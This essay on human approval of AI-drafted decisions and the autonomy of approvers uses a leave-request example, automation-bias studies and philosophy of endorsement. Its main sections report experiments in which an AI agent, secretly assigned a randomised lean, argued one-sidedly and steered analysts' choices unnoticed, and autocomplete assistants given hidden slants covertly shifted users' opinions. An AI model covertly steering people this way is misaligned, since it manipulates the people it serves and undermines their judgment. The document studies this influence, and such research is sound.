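# Human approval of AI-drafted decisions and the autonomy of the people who approve

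## What approval is and what self-governance requires

In human approval of AI-drafted decisions, an AI system drafts a decision and a person puts it into effect by accepting it. The draft may be a letter, a plan, a payment or a piece of computer code. The person who accepts, changes or rejects it is the approver. Hospitals, lenders, armed forces and software firms all use versions of this arrangement. It raises, in a new setting, the old philosophical question of whether people who approve what something else has drafted still govern their own conduct.

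For example, an employee asks for two weeks off in August. The company's personnel software checks the request against the staff rota and the leave policy, then drafts a polite refusal on the grounds that the team would be short-staffed. The draft appears on the manager's screen above buttons to approve or reject it. She reads it, sees nothing wrong and approves it, and the employee receives the refusal under her name.

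### The stages of the decision

Deciding on a leave request involves at least seven stages, though people rarely go through them in strict order.

| Stage | In the leave case | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the question | A request has come in and needs an answer | Software |
| Framing it | The question becomes whether the team will have enough people, and the employee's need for the time drops out | Software |
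| Listing options | Grant or refuse; nobody considers a shorter leave or a swap with a colleague | Software |
| Gathering evidence | The rota and the policy, but not the two holidays that the employee worked last year | Software |
| Weighing | Staffing counts for more than the employee's claim | Software |
| Choosing | Refusal | Software proposes, manager accepts or rejects |
| Carrying out | The letter goes out and the calendar changes | Software, once the manager approves |

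Approval reduces the manager's choice to accepting or rejecting the draft. She can still go back to the earlier stages by telephoning the employee, checking the rota herself or asking whether a colleague would swap. If she does, she is making her own decision, with the draft as material. Whether she does depends on factors beyond the two buttons, such as how much time she has, which records she can open, whether she can edit the letter and how much work a rejection will create for her.

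Engineers who study automation divide work in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. They stressed that automation replaces some of what people do and also changes what they do. Their list starts after someone has settled what the question is, and much depends on that earlier step in the leave case.

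Recent work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, also includes the approver. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank five roles a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their running example of an agent writing a report, a consultant describes what the report should be like, while an approver confirms the format the agent has already picked, or rejects it and receives alternatives. Feng and colleagues think the approver's role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its unsolved problems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five roles and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for underwater machines that people steer remotely.

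In this engineering literature, "autonomy" means how far a machine's developers let it run without the user. This differs from human autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call the engineering sense functional autonomy and attribute it to bees and robot vacuum cleaners, which cannot weigh the value of new ends.

### Autonomy and its two conditions

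Autonomy, or self-governance, means deciding and acting by one's own values and reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides its requirements into competence conditions and authenticity conditions. Competence conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the values and motives behind an act be the person's own and not the product of manipulation or other illegitimate influence.

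Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, set out the philosopher John Christman's more exact version of the competence and authenticity conditions. For Christman, each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient. A competent person has basic values, can form effective intentions from them and can reflect on them critically. Those values are authentic if the person would not be alienated from them if they reflected on them at length, in a range of conditions and with attention to how they came to hold them. Alienation here means finding a value incompatible with one's sense of who one is over time. Because the authenticity test is hypothetical, a manager who approves decisions quickly can pass it without having reflected at all.

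For the manager, competence means understanding the leave rules well enough to recognise a bad refusal, and having the self-control to stop at one on a busy afternoon. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies both conditions to people deciding with AI support, and adds the ability to tell when to doubt. Radiologists who see that a patient has failed to hold their breath during a scan know that the image will be worse. AI systems mostly lack such warning signs, so their users fall back on general claims about reliability. Authenticity concerns whether the manager's view that staffing outranks the employee's claim is her own. She may have held it for years, or she may have picked it up from a few hundred drafts without noticing.

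A person can have autonomy over a particular decision or over her life as a whole. Rubel and colleagues imagine Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but whose employer ignores her requests for different projects. She lacks autonomy over her work but has it overall. They also imagine Bari, who has wide latitude in how she meets her family's strict expectations but almost none in whether to meet them. Similarly, a manager who governs none of her leave letters may still govern her life, and may even govern it better because she has the afternoon free. Buijsman and colleagues accept this kind of tradeoff when programmers lose some skill at writing code unaided, but are much less willing to accept it when people give up judgment or control over their values. People who worry about AI often don't separate the two kinds of autonomy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*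 (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts the delegation of key decisions and the loss of the ability to shape a fulfilling life under one heading. Whether the first leads to the second needs to be argued, since it depends on which decisions a person hands over and how many.

Autonomy is also different from getting the answer right. The refusal may be what the leave policy requires even if the manager contributed nothing to it, and a manager who thinks the matter through alone may still refuse wrongly.

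A person can also be legally responsible for a decision without having made it autonomously, since a signature can make the manager or her employer answerable for a refusal that she never weighed. Being answerable can even lead people to rely on automated tools. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them anyway because the tools lowered the professional risk of a decision.

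Feeling in charge is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks, notes that psychologists stress a sense of ownership over one's actions. But Laitinen and Sahlgren treat the sense of autonomy as fallible and distinct from autonomy itself. A survey asking managers whether they feel in control would measure only that feeling. Autonomy itself is harder to measure, partly because researchers have no agreed definition of it for people who work with AI.

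### Whose self-governance is at stake

The decision also affects the employee, who has plans for August. Most research on autonomy and automated decisions, as Buijsman and colleagues observe, concerns people in her position, such as job candidates screened by an algorithm or prisoners whose parole depends on one. Her interests and the manager's can diverge. A manager may deliberate with great care and still override her plans for no good reason. A manager may also approve a generous answer without reading it, which lets the employee live as she wants.

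Self-governance also matters for the group in whose name the decision is made. Suppose the company and its staff agreed on a leave policy that favours parents of young children, but the software came with a default that ranks requests by staffing alone. Every manager might be content with every refusal, yet the company would have stopped following its own policy. Asking the managers individually whether they stood by their decisions would not reveal this.

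### Whether the power to refuse is enough

The simplest argument that approval suffices is that the manager can reject any draft. No refusal goes out unless she allows it, so she is in control of it. Ministers have also long signed letters that officials wrote, and judges have signed opinions that clerks drafted, yet hardly anyone thinks they have stopped governing their own conduct. The theory of autonomy lends some support. Laitinen and Sahlgren count consenting to guidance by others among the things that a self-ruling person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must cover most adults, which would be hard to reconcile with a standard that excluded everyone who signs another person's draft.

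A person who can only accept or refuse a draft has not governed its content. Suppose a manager could answer a leave request in ten ways, ranging from a full grant through shorter leaves and swaps to a flat refusal. The software has picked one, and she can only approve or reject it. If she rejects it, nine options remain and she still has no decision. In the usual distinction, freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the values that move the person are their own. The reject button gives the manager a limited freedom, but it does not settle whether the reasons for her refusal are her own.

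A defender can reply that a minister is in the same position, but the strength of that reply depends largely on whether the comparison with human assistants is fair. A judge chooses a clerk, gives instructions and can ask why a paragraph reads as it does. Over some months the clerk learns what the judge cares about. Buijsman and colleagues argue that users of opaque AI systems often have only outputs and accuracy scores to go on. A language model will produce reasons on request, but these may not be what led to the draft, which is sometimes true of a clerk's reasons too. AI systems and human assistants also differ in their loyalties. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* argues that algorithms can represent the interests of third parties, though users often see them as impartial extensions of themselves. Human assistants have outside loyalties as well, but a manager has a better chance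 of knowing what they are.

People may also trust human and software helpers differently. Jovchevski and colleagues gather several experiments on this. In one, by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 students read identical reasoning and judged it more objective when it was attributed to a computer than to a human adviser. In another, by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. In a game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Other studies have found the opposite tendency, with people avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even where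 it outperforms them. These experiments tested advice and expectations, and no participant signed a draft, so they bear on the minister and the manager only indirectly. Still, they give a reason not to assume that people who rely sensibly on clerks will do the same with software.

### Automation bias

A reject button protects the manager's judgment only if she looks for reasons to reject a draft and acts on any she finds. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that this bias erodes the user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. The same concern appears in the military debate on meaningful human control.

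The bias produces errors of commission, where a user follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, where a user does nothing because no prompt came. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it made that mistake, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In the office, an error of omission would be the manager failing to notice, because the software raised no flag, that an employee has taken no leave all year.

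A person is biased in this sense only if contrary evidence was within her reach. A manager who has to clear 300 letters by noon and has no access to the rota is not biased; whoever set up her work is at fault. If she could have checked but did not, Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias and compare it to negligence. If she has seen the contrary evidence and follows the draft anyway, they call the bias strong. Their example is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the software's. The change improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Deference that looked the same therefore sometimes helped, and counting errors cannot by itself show whether the experts governed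 their judgments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In a study by Skitka and colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, accountability reduced the bias, but only when participants had to answer for overall performance or for accuracy.

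It is easier to tell that a biased approver has made a mistake than that she has lost autonomy. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who is confident a draft is wrong but follows it anyway acts against her own belief and so fails to govern herself. They concede that this argument does not apply to someone who is unsure and trusts the software more than herself, since she may then have reasoned that she should follow it. They add that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on a task that people cannot check. They would begin to doubt such a person's autonomy if she kept deferring in the same way as the software's errors accumulated.

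The unsure manager is a hard case because philosophers disagree about what makes a person autonomous. Some look to present endorsement, meaning whether she accepts the refusal as her own when she reflects on it. Others look to her history, including how she came to care about staffing as much as she does. A third group considers whether her plans and policies are coherent over time, which cannot be judged from a single click. A fourth considers her competence, meaning her ability to respond to the reasons for and against the leave.

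## Analysts who adopted their AI agent's choices

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which coin flips settled most of the participants' choices of method without their knowledge. The participants were experts with time to think, and about half of them later rated the result as more their own than the AI system's. This makes it harder to hold that endorsing a decision now is enough to make it one's own. On that view, the unsure manager governs the refusal as long as she accepts it when she thinks it over.

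### The experiment

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary for general readers, starts from the common assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They recruited practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with whether one thing causes another. Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs and discusses the work with its user. They had to find out whether an advisory programme had raised productivity on the farms of a fictional cooperative, and then recommend whether to roll it out or discontinue it.

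Each analyst faced four choices of method before the final recommendation, and each choice had two options that a competent statistician could defend. For each analyst, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. The researchers call the assigned side the agent's lean, and they did not tell participants about it. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, it also had to avoid distorting the data and change its position if the evidence went against it.

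Most research on automation bias counts how often people accept a wrong output, as Rosbach's study did with the pathologists. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not do that, because neither option was wrong. Instead, they could use 50% as a baseline, because the agent's lean was randomised. If the lean had no effect, analysts would choose the agent's option half the time, whatever their own preferences.

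The table below shows the four choices. The options come from Anthropic's diagram, as reproduced in Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*. The rates of agreement come from *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report by Obozrevatel. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who sided with the agent | Implied share who followed it |
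|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by production | 90% | 80% |
| How to compare them | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% | 64% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62% |

### How much the agents settled

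Across the four choices, analysts sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, since an analyst who ignored the agent completely would still have matched it on half the choices. Suppose that in a share *f* of choices the analyst always follows the agent, and that in the rest the analyst pays it no attention. Then

0.86 = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2

and *f* is 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues report the same number as a direct effect: the agent's lean towards an option raised the probability that analysts chose it by 72 percentage points.

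The calculation assumes that nobody opposes the agent on principle. If analysts did so in a share *d* of choices, then *f* − *d* = 0.72, so the share *f* that followed the agent would be higher than 72 per cent. The 72 per cent is also a share of choices, so it could equally mean that 72 per cent of analysts always followed the agent or that every analyst followed it on about 72 per cent of choices.

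Following the agent doesn't change an analyst's choice when the agent favours what the analyst would have picked anyway. If each analyst working alone would have picked one of the two options, the coin would have landed on that option half the time. On that further assumption, the agents changed about 36 per cent of the choices, which is half of 72.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. Mediafax reports that they changed their choice 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them. The 6 per cent roughly indicates how often these analysts would have changed their minds without opposition. If the coin split these cases evenly, they ended up choosing the agent's option 77 per cent of the time, and the same formula gives an *f* of 0.54. Having their own view therefore seems to have protected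 them somewhat from the agent's influence, though analysts who spoke up first may have been more experienced or more confident than the others.

The agents had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Fifty-four per cent of analysts recommended rolling out the programme when the agent favoured this, and 36 per cent did so when it favoured the alternative. With about 25 analysts on each side, the gap is four or five people. In the main analysis the effect was 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, so a gap at least this large would occur about seven times in a hundred if the agent's preference had no effect. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, adds that the unadjusted p-value was 0.037 and that both figures come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction only. Each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four choices of method, so the researchers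 had a quarter as much data on recommendations.

When the analysts made their recommendation, Obozrevatel explains, they had their own results and a threshold to compare them with, a 3 to 4 per cent improvement in productivity. But those results depended on the methods. In an exploratory analysis that they had not preregistered, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue from the leans on the four methods alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right in 61 per cent of cases. An analyst could have thought hard and independently about the last step and still have made a recommendation that the coin tosses had largely determined. A manager is in a similar position when the software has framed the leave request for her.

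The experiment does not measure how much agents influence analysts in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to make an effect detectable and used only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. A session of about an hour is also too short to reveal any loss of skill. The results are not evidence against using agents. Of the eleven other analysts who chose to work without an agent, six made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the fifty who had one. The eleven also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. However, Mediafax notes that they had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference.

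### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those decisions, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. In the closing questionnaire, 52 per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

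These ratings were a poor measure of the agents' influence. According to Obozrevatel, the agents swayed analysts who felt the recommendation was their own about as much as they swayed those who credited the agent with the leading role. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the rest.

Analysts can leave the AI agent out of their explanations without denying its influence. A statistician asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally justify the measure rather than explain how she came to favour it. Estate agents came closer to denial in an older experiment. As The Transmitter describes it, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, which swayed both groups' judgments equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features,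 the neighbourhood and their own professional judgment.

### Three accounts of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, began from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or be rid of a first-order desire. When a person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. His unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, but wants to act on his desire to abstain. His willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, and other philosophers then developed his idea into an account of autonomy.

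Suppose an analyst's agent argued for measuring crop yield per hectare because fuel and fertiliser prices swing from year to year and would add noise to any measure based on cost. She found this convincing, used the measure, and is now glad that this reason moved her. She has the second-order volition that Frankfurt requires. She would have it even if she had agreed mainly to save time, as long as she was content to be someone who saves time on such choices. She would lack it if, like the unwilling addict, she wished she could stop giving in to the agent.

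Gerald Dworkin accepted much of this picture but was more concerned with where the endorsement came from. In essays of the 1970s he added a requirement of procedural independence, meaning that nobody has shaped the person's reflection by hypnosis, deception or other methods that undermine it. His later book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) puts more weight on people's capacity, exercised over a whole life, to reflect critically on their desires and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order values. The analyst clearly has that capacity, and one afternoon with an agent does little to reduce it. Her procedural independence is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the agent's arguments engaged her critical abilities or bypassed them, and her endorsement alone does not show which.

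In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority over the others. He distinguished what people desire from what they value. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face without thinking it would be at all good to do so. For Watson, people act freely when they do what they judge best in light of their values. The analyst values an accurate answer for the cooperative and judges that yield per hectare will provide one, so she passes this test too.

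She passes it rather easily, though, because accuracy and usefulness to the cooperative were compatible with either measure. If the coin had landed the other way, she might well have judged yield per unit of cost to be best, and she would have acted on the same values. Watson's account works well for identifying people who act against what they value, like the squash player, but the analyst has no such conflict.

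The questionnaire asked analysts whose recommendation it was, so the 52 per cent figure does not measure how many of them met any of these standards. A person can fully endorse something they credit to someone else, as when a minister stands by a speech that an official wrote. The share of analysts who endorsed their recommendation may therefore have been well above half.

### Where endorsement comes to an end

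Accounts of this kind face a regress. If a second-order volition makes the first-order desire the analyst's own, something must make that volition her own too. A third-order volition would need the same backing, and so on. Frankfurt replies in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) by comparing reflection to checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once she is confident that another check would give the same result. Likewise, she can stop reflecting on a desire once she has no unresolved conflict about it.

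The comparison suits the analysts, who check results for a living, but it also shows a weakness in their position. Checks help only if they don't all share the same mistake. When an analyst justifies a choice with the agent's arguments, her standard for approving it may also have come from the agent. If she asks the agent whether the measure is sound and the answer satisfies her, she has stopped checking in a way that Frankfurt allows. But she is rather like the man in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true.

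Watson has a better reply, because values are not just further desires in the hierarchy. The analyst was committed to accuracy years before she began using the agent. That commitment explains why she does careful work, but not why she chose yield per hectare. For that she needed a view about how much unstable prices matter compared with what farmers spend, and she may have acquired that view the same afternoon.

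Even if reflection can stop at a point that is not arbitrary, someone else may have arranged for it to stop there. In *Autonomous Agents*, Alfred Mele (1995) imagines two philosophy professors. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed herself. Beth is equally gifted but has other interests, until her dean hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her working life just as Ann does, yet it seems wrong to call her equally self-governing. Christman's historical conditions fit this judgment, but Frankfurt had held in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975) that when people identify with what moves them, it does not matter how they came to do so.

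Unlike Beth, the analysts kept their basic values, and their agents gave them arguments. The experiment also measured the agents' influence, which Mele's story cannot do. Only a coin flip determined which method each analyst's agent favoured, and the two groups mostly made opposite choices. The agents' influence was about as strong on analysts who regarded the result as their own as on those who did not. An outsider who hears an analyst sincerely say "this was my judgment" therefore learns very little about whether the agent determined the choice. Someone who follows Frankfurt can reply that the cause of an endorsement is irrelevant, but even they should not treat a sincere endorsement as evidence that the person would have reached the same decision without the draft.

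### Whether this was ordinary persuasion

The main defence of the analysts is that the agents influenced them without reducing their autonomy. As TecnoAndroid puts it, following a convincing and methodologically sensible line of reasoning does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. People learn most of what they know from others, and a statistician who adopts a method because a colleague made a good case for it has used her judgment. The analysts could also question or overrule the agent. Of those who had stated a view that the agent then opposed, 40 per cent kept their view.

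An analyst may have good reason to care which of two methods she uses, even if she considers them equally defensible. Here the choice of methods largely determined the recommendation, which was about whether farmers would keep the programme. A defender might argue that an analyst loses nothing by letting the agent pick, just as she loses nothing by letting a friend choose the restaurant, but that comparison does not fit these facts very well.

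The random assignment raises a further difficulty. The farms, the data and the merits of each option were the same for everyone, and only the agent's side varied. The difference in what analysts chose must therefore come from what the agents did. The defender can answer that each group heard different good reasons and responded to them. This is true, but people consult experts in the hope of responding to the reasons there are, and responding only to the reasons they happened to hear falls short of that.

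Chance affects other convictions too. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that he believed in a sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and that he would probably have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard instead of Oxford. W. V. Quine, the distinction's best-known critic, taught at Harvard. This disturbed Cohen, but it would be odd to conclude that he had no convictions of his own. Chance exposure to an argument therefore doesn't by itself show that someone failed to govern themselves in accepting it. However, Cohen knew which way Oxford leaned and had years to read the other side.

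The experiment deliberately set the agents' preferences by coin flip. Outside the laboratory, an agent's preferences come from its training, which may have given it good judgment about methods. An analyst who followed such an agent would be responding to the methods' merits, so the experiment leaves out one of the better reasons for taking an agent's advice. But training may also produce preferences that have no merit. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report, quotes the researchers' warning that preferences nobody chose, whether arbitrary or at odds with people's interests, could influence important policies. A single model may also give everyone the same advice, whereas the coin flips gave different analysts different advice. Research teams could then appear to confirm one another when they reached the same conclusion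 only because they used the same model.

Concealment is a more serious problem for the defence. When a colleague argues for a method, the listener can assess the argument and also treat his support as a sign that he has compared the alternatives. In the experiment that sign was false, because a coin toss had decided which method the agent argued for. A human consultant who chose a method that way and then recommended it with conviction would have misled the client, even if everything he said about the method was true. No participant knew about the coin toss, so it is unknown how much of the effect depended on concealing it. The researchers could find out by telling another group about it. In everyday use there is no concealed coin toss and usually no intention to mislead, so the charge of manipulation is weaker. The user still cannot make the right allowance for the advice, because she probably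 does not know which way of weighting farms the model favours.

Courts depend on one-sided argument, so it need not be a fault, but a judge hears both parties and knows whom each lawyer represents. The analysts heard only one side. They might have supplied the other themselves, since anyone trained in causal inference knows the arguments for difference-in-differences. Obozrevatel reports the researchers' explanation of why this may not happen: experts often form their view during the work, so an agent that argues well for one option can pass on its assumptions before they have properly considered the alternative.

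Experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro suggest that people can forget that a question is open. Their 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say that they did not know. They chose that option far less often when an AI system offered suggestions, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect. The analysts were not following false suggestions, so the experiments are comparable only in showing how readily people let a suggested answer replace doubt.

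Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the case for both options and ask for the expert's opinion before giving their own. They also want organisations to decide explicitly which decisions must stay with people. Presenting both cases deals directly with the one-sidedness. Asking first looks less promising on its own, because analysts who had already stated a view abandoned it 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. They might hold on to their view better if they also had to write down their reasons.

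The persuasion defence applies to an analyst who considered the alternative and found the agent's case better, but not to one who accepted the agent's case because it was the one she was given. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants "were persuaded or went along", and the rate of agreement would be the same either way.

### Answering for a borrowed argument

Andrea Westlund offers a way to tell these analysts apart. In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003) and *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), she argues that autonomy lies in a readiness to answer for the commitments that guide one's actions. Autonomous people, on her view, treat other people's critical questions as calling for a response. She is particularly interested in people who defer, such as a wife who always puts her husband's wishes first. Westlund considers such a wife autonomous if she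 can explain what she finds worthwhile in living this way and takes objections to it seriously. A wife who can only repeat that it is what her husband wants, and sees nothing further to discuss, is not autonomous on this account, even if she endorses her life wholeheartedly.

On this view, an analyst can defer to an agent and use its arguments and still be autonomous. Her answers do not have to be original. Nearly all statisticians who use difference-in-differences learned the case for it from someone else. A borrowed argument counts as the analyst's own answer if she knows what it assumes, can deal with an objection and can say what would change her mind.

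Repeating the agent's argument does not show that an analyst was persuaded by it, since one who had simply gone along might repeat it as a convenient justification. The researchers could have better distinguished persuaded analysts from those who went along by showing each analyst the case for the option she turned down and asking for a reply. They already had the material, because the agents had argued for both options with different participants.

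Whether the analyst has to mention the agent depends on what the other person wants to know. She can fully answer the cooperative's question about why she measured yield per hectare by giving a good reason. But if it asks how she reached that choice, leaving out the agent is misleading. The cooperative might hire a second analyst as a check, and it would need to know that the same model had advised both.

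Turner, commenting on the experiment, sets himself a standard much like Westlund's. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the research question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. The analyst can't meet the second requirement by copying from a one-sided case. Four choices with two options each make sixteen possible analyses, and an agent could help her run them all to find out whether the recommendation depended on choices she had barely thought about. Turner also suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

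Readiness to answer is an imperfect test. It can be too strict, because experienced people sometimes see that a method is wrong before they can say why. It can also be too easy, because the analyst can get a reply to every objection from the agent that supplied the first argument. Consulting the agent is as acceptable as a lawyer looking up a case. But if the analyst cannot tell a good reply from a bad one, she is only relaying the agent's answers, and the cooperative could question the agent directly.

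## Opinions and personal messages written with a chatbot

The analysts in the farm experiment knew that their agent was making a case to them. Writing assistants can influence people less noticeably, by suggesting how to finish a sentence. In experiments with such assistants, people's opinions moved towards the suggestions, and most of them denied that this had happened. By contrast, in records of real conversations with a chatbot, some users sent a message that the chatbot had drafted and then protested that it wasn't really them. Frankfurt considered only what a person accepts now, whereas Christman also asks whether they would still accept it if they knew how they came to accept it.

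### Opinions that moved unnoticed

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States whether social media is good for society. Participants wrote at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock discussion page. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. It was built on GPT-3, a language model that is now long out of date. The researchers had given the assistant a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, for half of these participants, or why it is bad, for the other half. Participants could accept the suggested words one at a time, ask for a new suggestion or ignore it.

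Independent judges then rated the sentences and found that participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good for society, and those with the hostile assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of this effect, as the assistants moved the posts of the fastest writers by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. Participants still wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant.

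Their opinions shifted as well as their writing. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. If the assistant turned nobody against social media, it was responsible for about ten in every 45 of these favourable answers. The people who gave them had no obvious way to tell whether theirs was one of the ten. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions, which is small for one person but could matter if millions used the same assistant.

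Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the view the suggestions promoted thought them unbalanced, as did 30 per cent of those who disagreed. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues sorted people into these groups by asking them afterwards what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant may have influenced those memories too.

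Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 of them wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, some wrote unaided, and some read the assistant's arguments as a list before they began. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

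About 30 per cent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Scientific American describes the same result among people who left the suggestions unused on other topics. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, reading the suggestions was apparently enough to change their opinions, which counts against the view that the power to refuse protects an approver's judgment.

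In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking each to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those who wrote unaided did not. Most users again called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. "It's the subtlest of manipulations," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

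It isn't clear how the suggestions changed people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments simply convinced people, because the slant appeared from the first sentence instead of building up. That is weak evidence, since accepting a few suggested words would slant a first sentence even if the writer's opinion had not yet changed. People may instead infer what they think partly from what they have just written. Williams-Ceci also mentions that people may adjust an opinion to match their words, or that the assistant's points may come to mind more easily afterwards. None of these possibilities would explain very well why people who accepted no suggestions also changed their opinions, unless the suggestions influenced the sentences they wrote themselves.

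### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues expected people to resist the assistant if they knew about its bias, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. They warned some participants before the task and told others immediately after it. Dolan reports that neither measure reduced the shift.

One explanation is that a warning helps people discount a claim, but the writers treated the suggestions as possible next words rather than as claims. Another is that people believed the warning but thought it applied to somebody else, which would fit with many participants denying that they were influenced. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion to work. But people often stop reading notices they see all the time, so this would need testing over weeks instead of minutes.

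Disclosing an assistant's bias is still useful, because it gives people a reason to turn the assistant off or choose another. But people who know about the bias and keep using the assistant do not necessarily correct for it. An employer who told staff that a drafting tool favours refusals could not assume that they would then correct for this when approving drafts.

The experiments are limited evidence about ordinary writing because the researchers deliberately biased the assistants and each person used one for a few minutes. Nobody knows whether the shifts last or whether they grow with repeated use.

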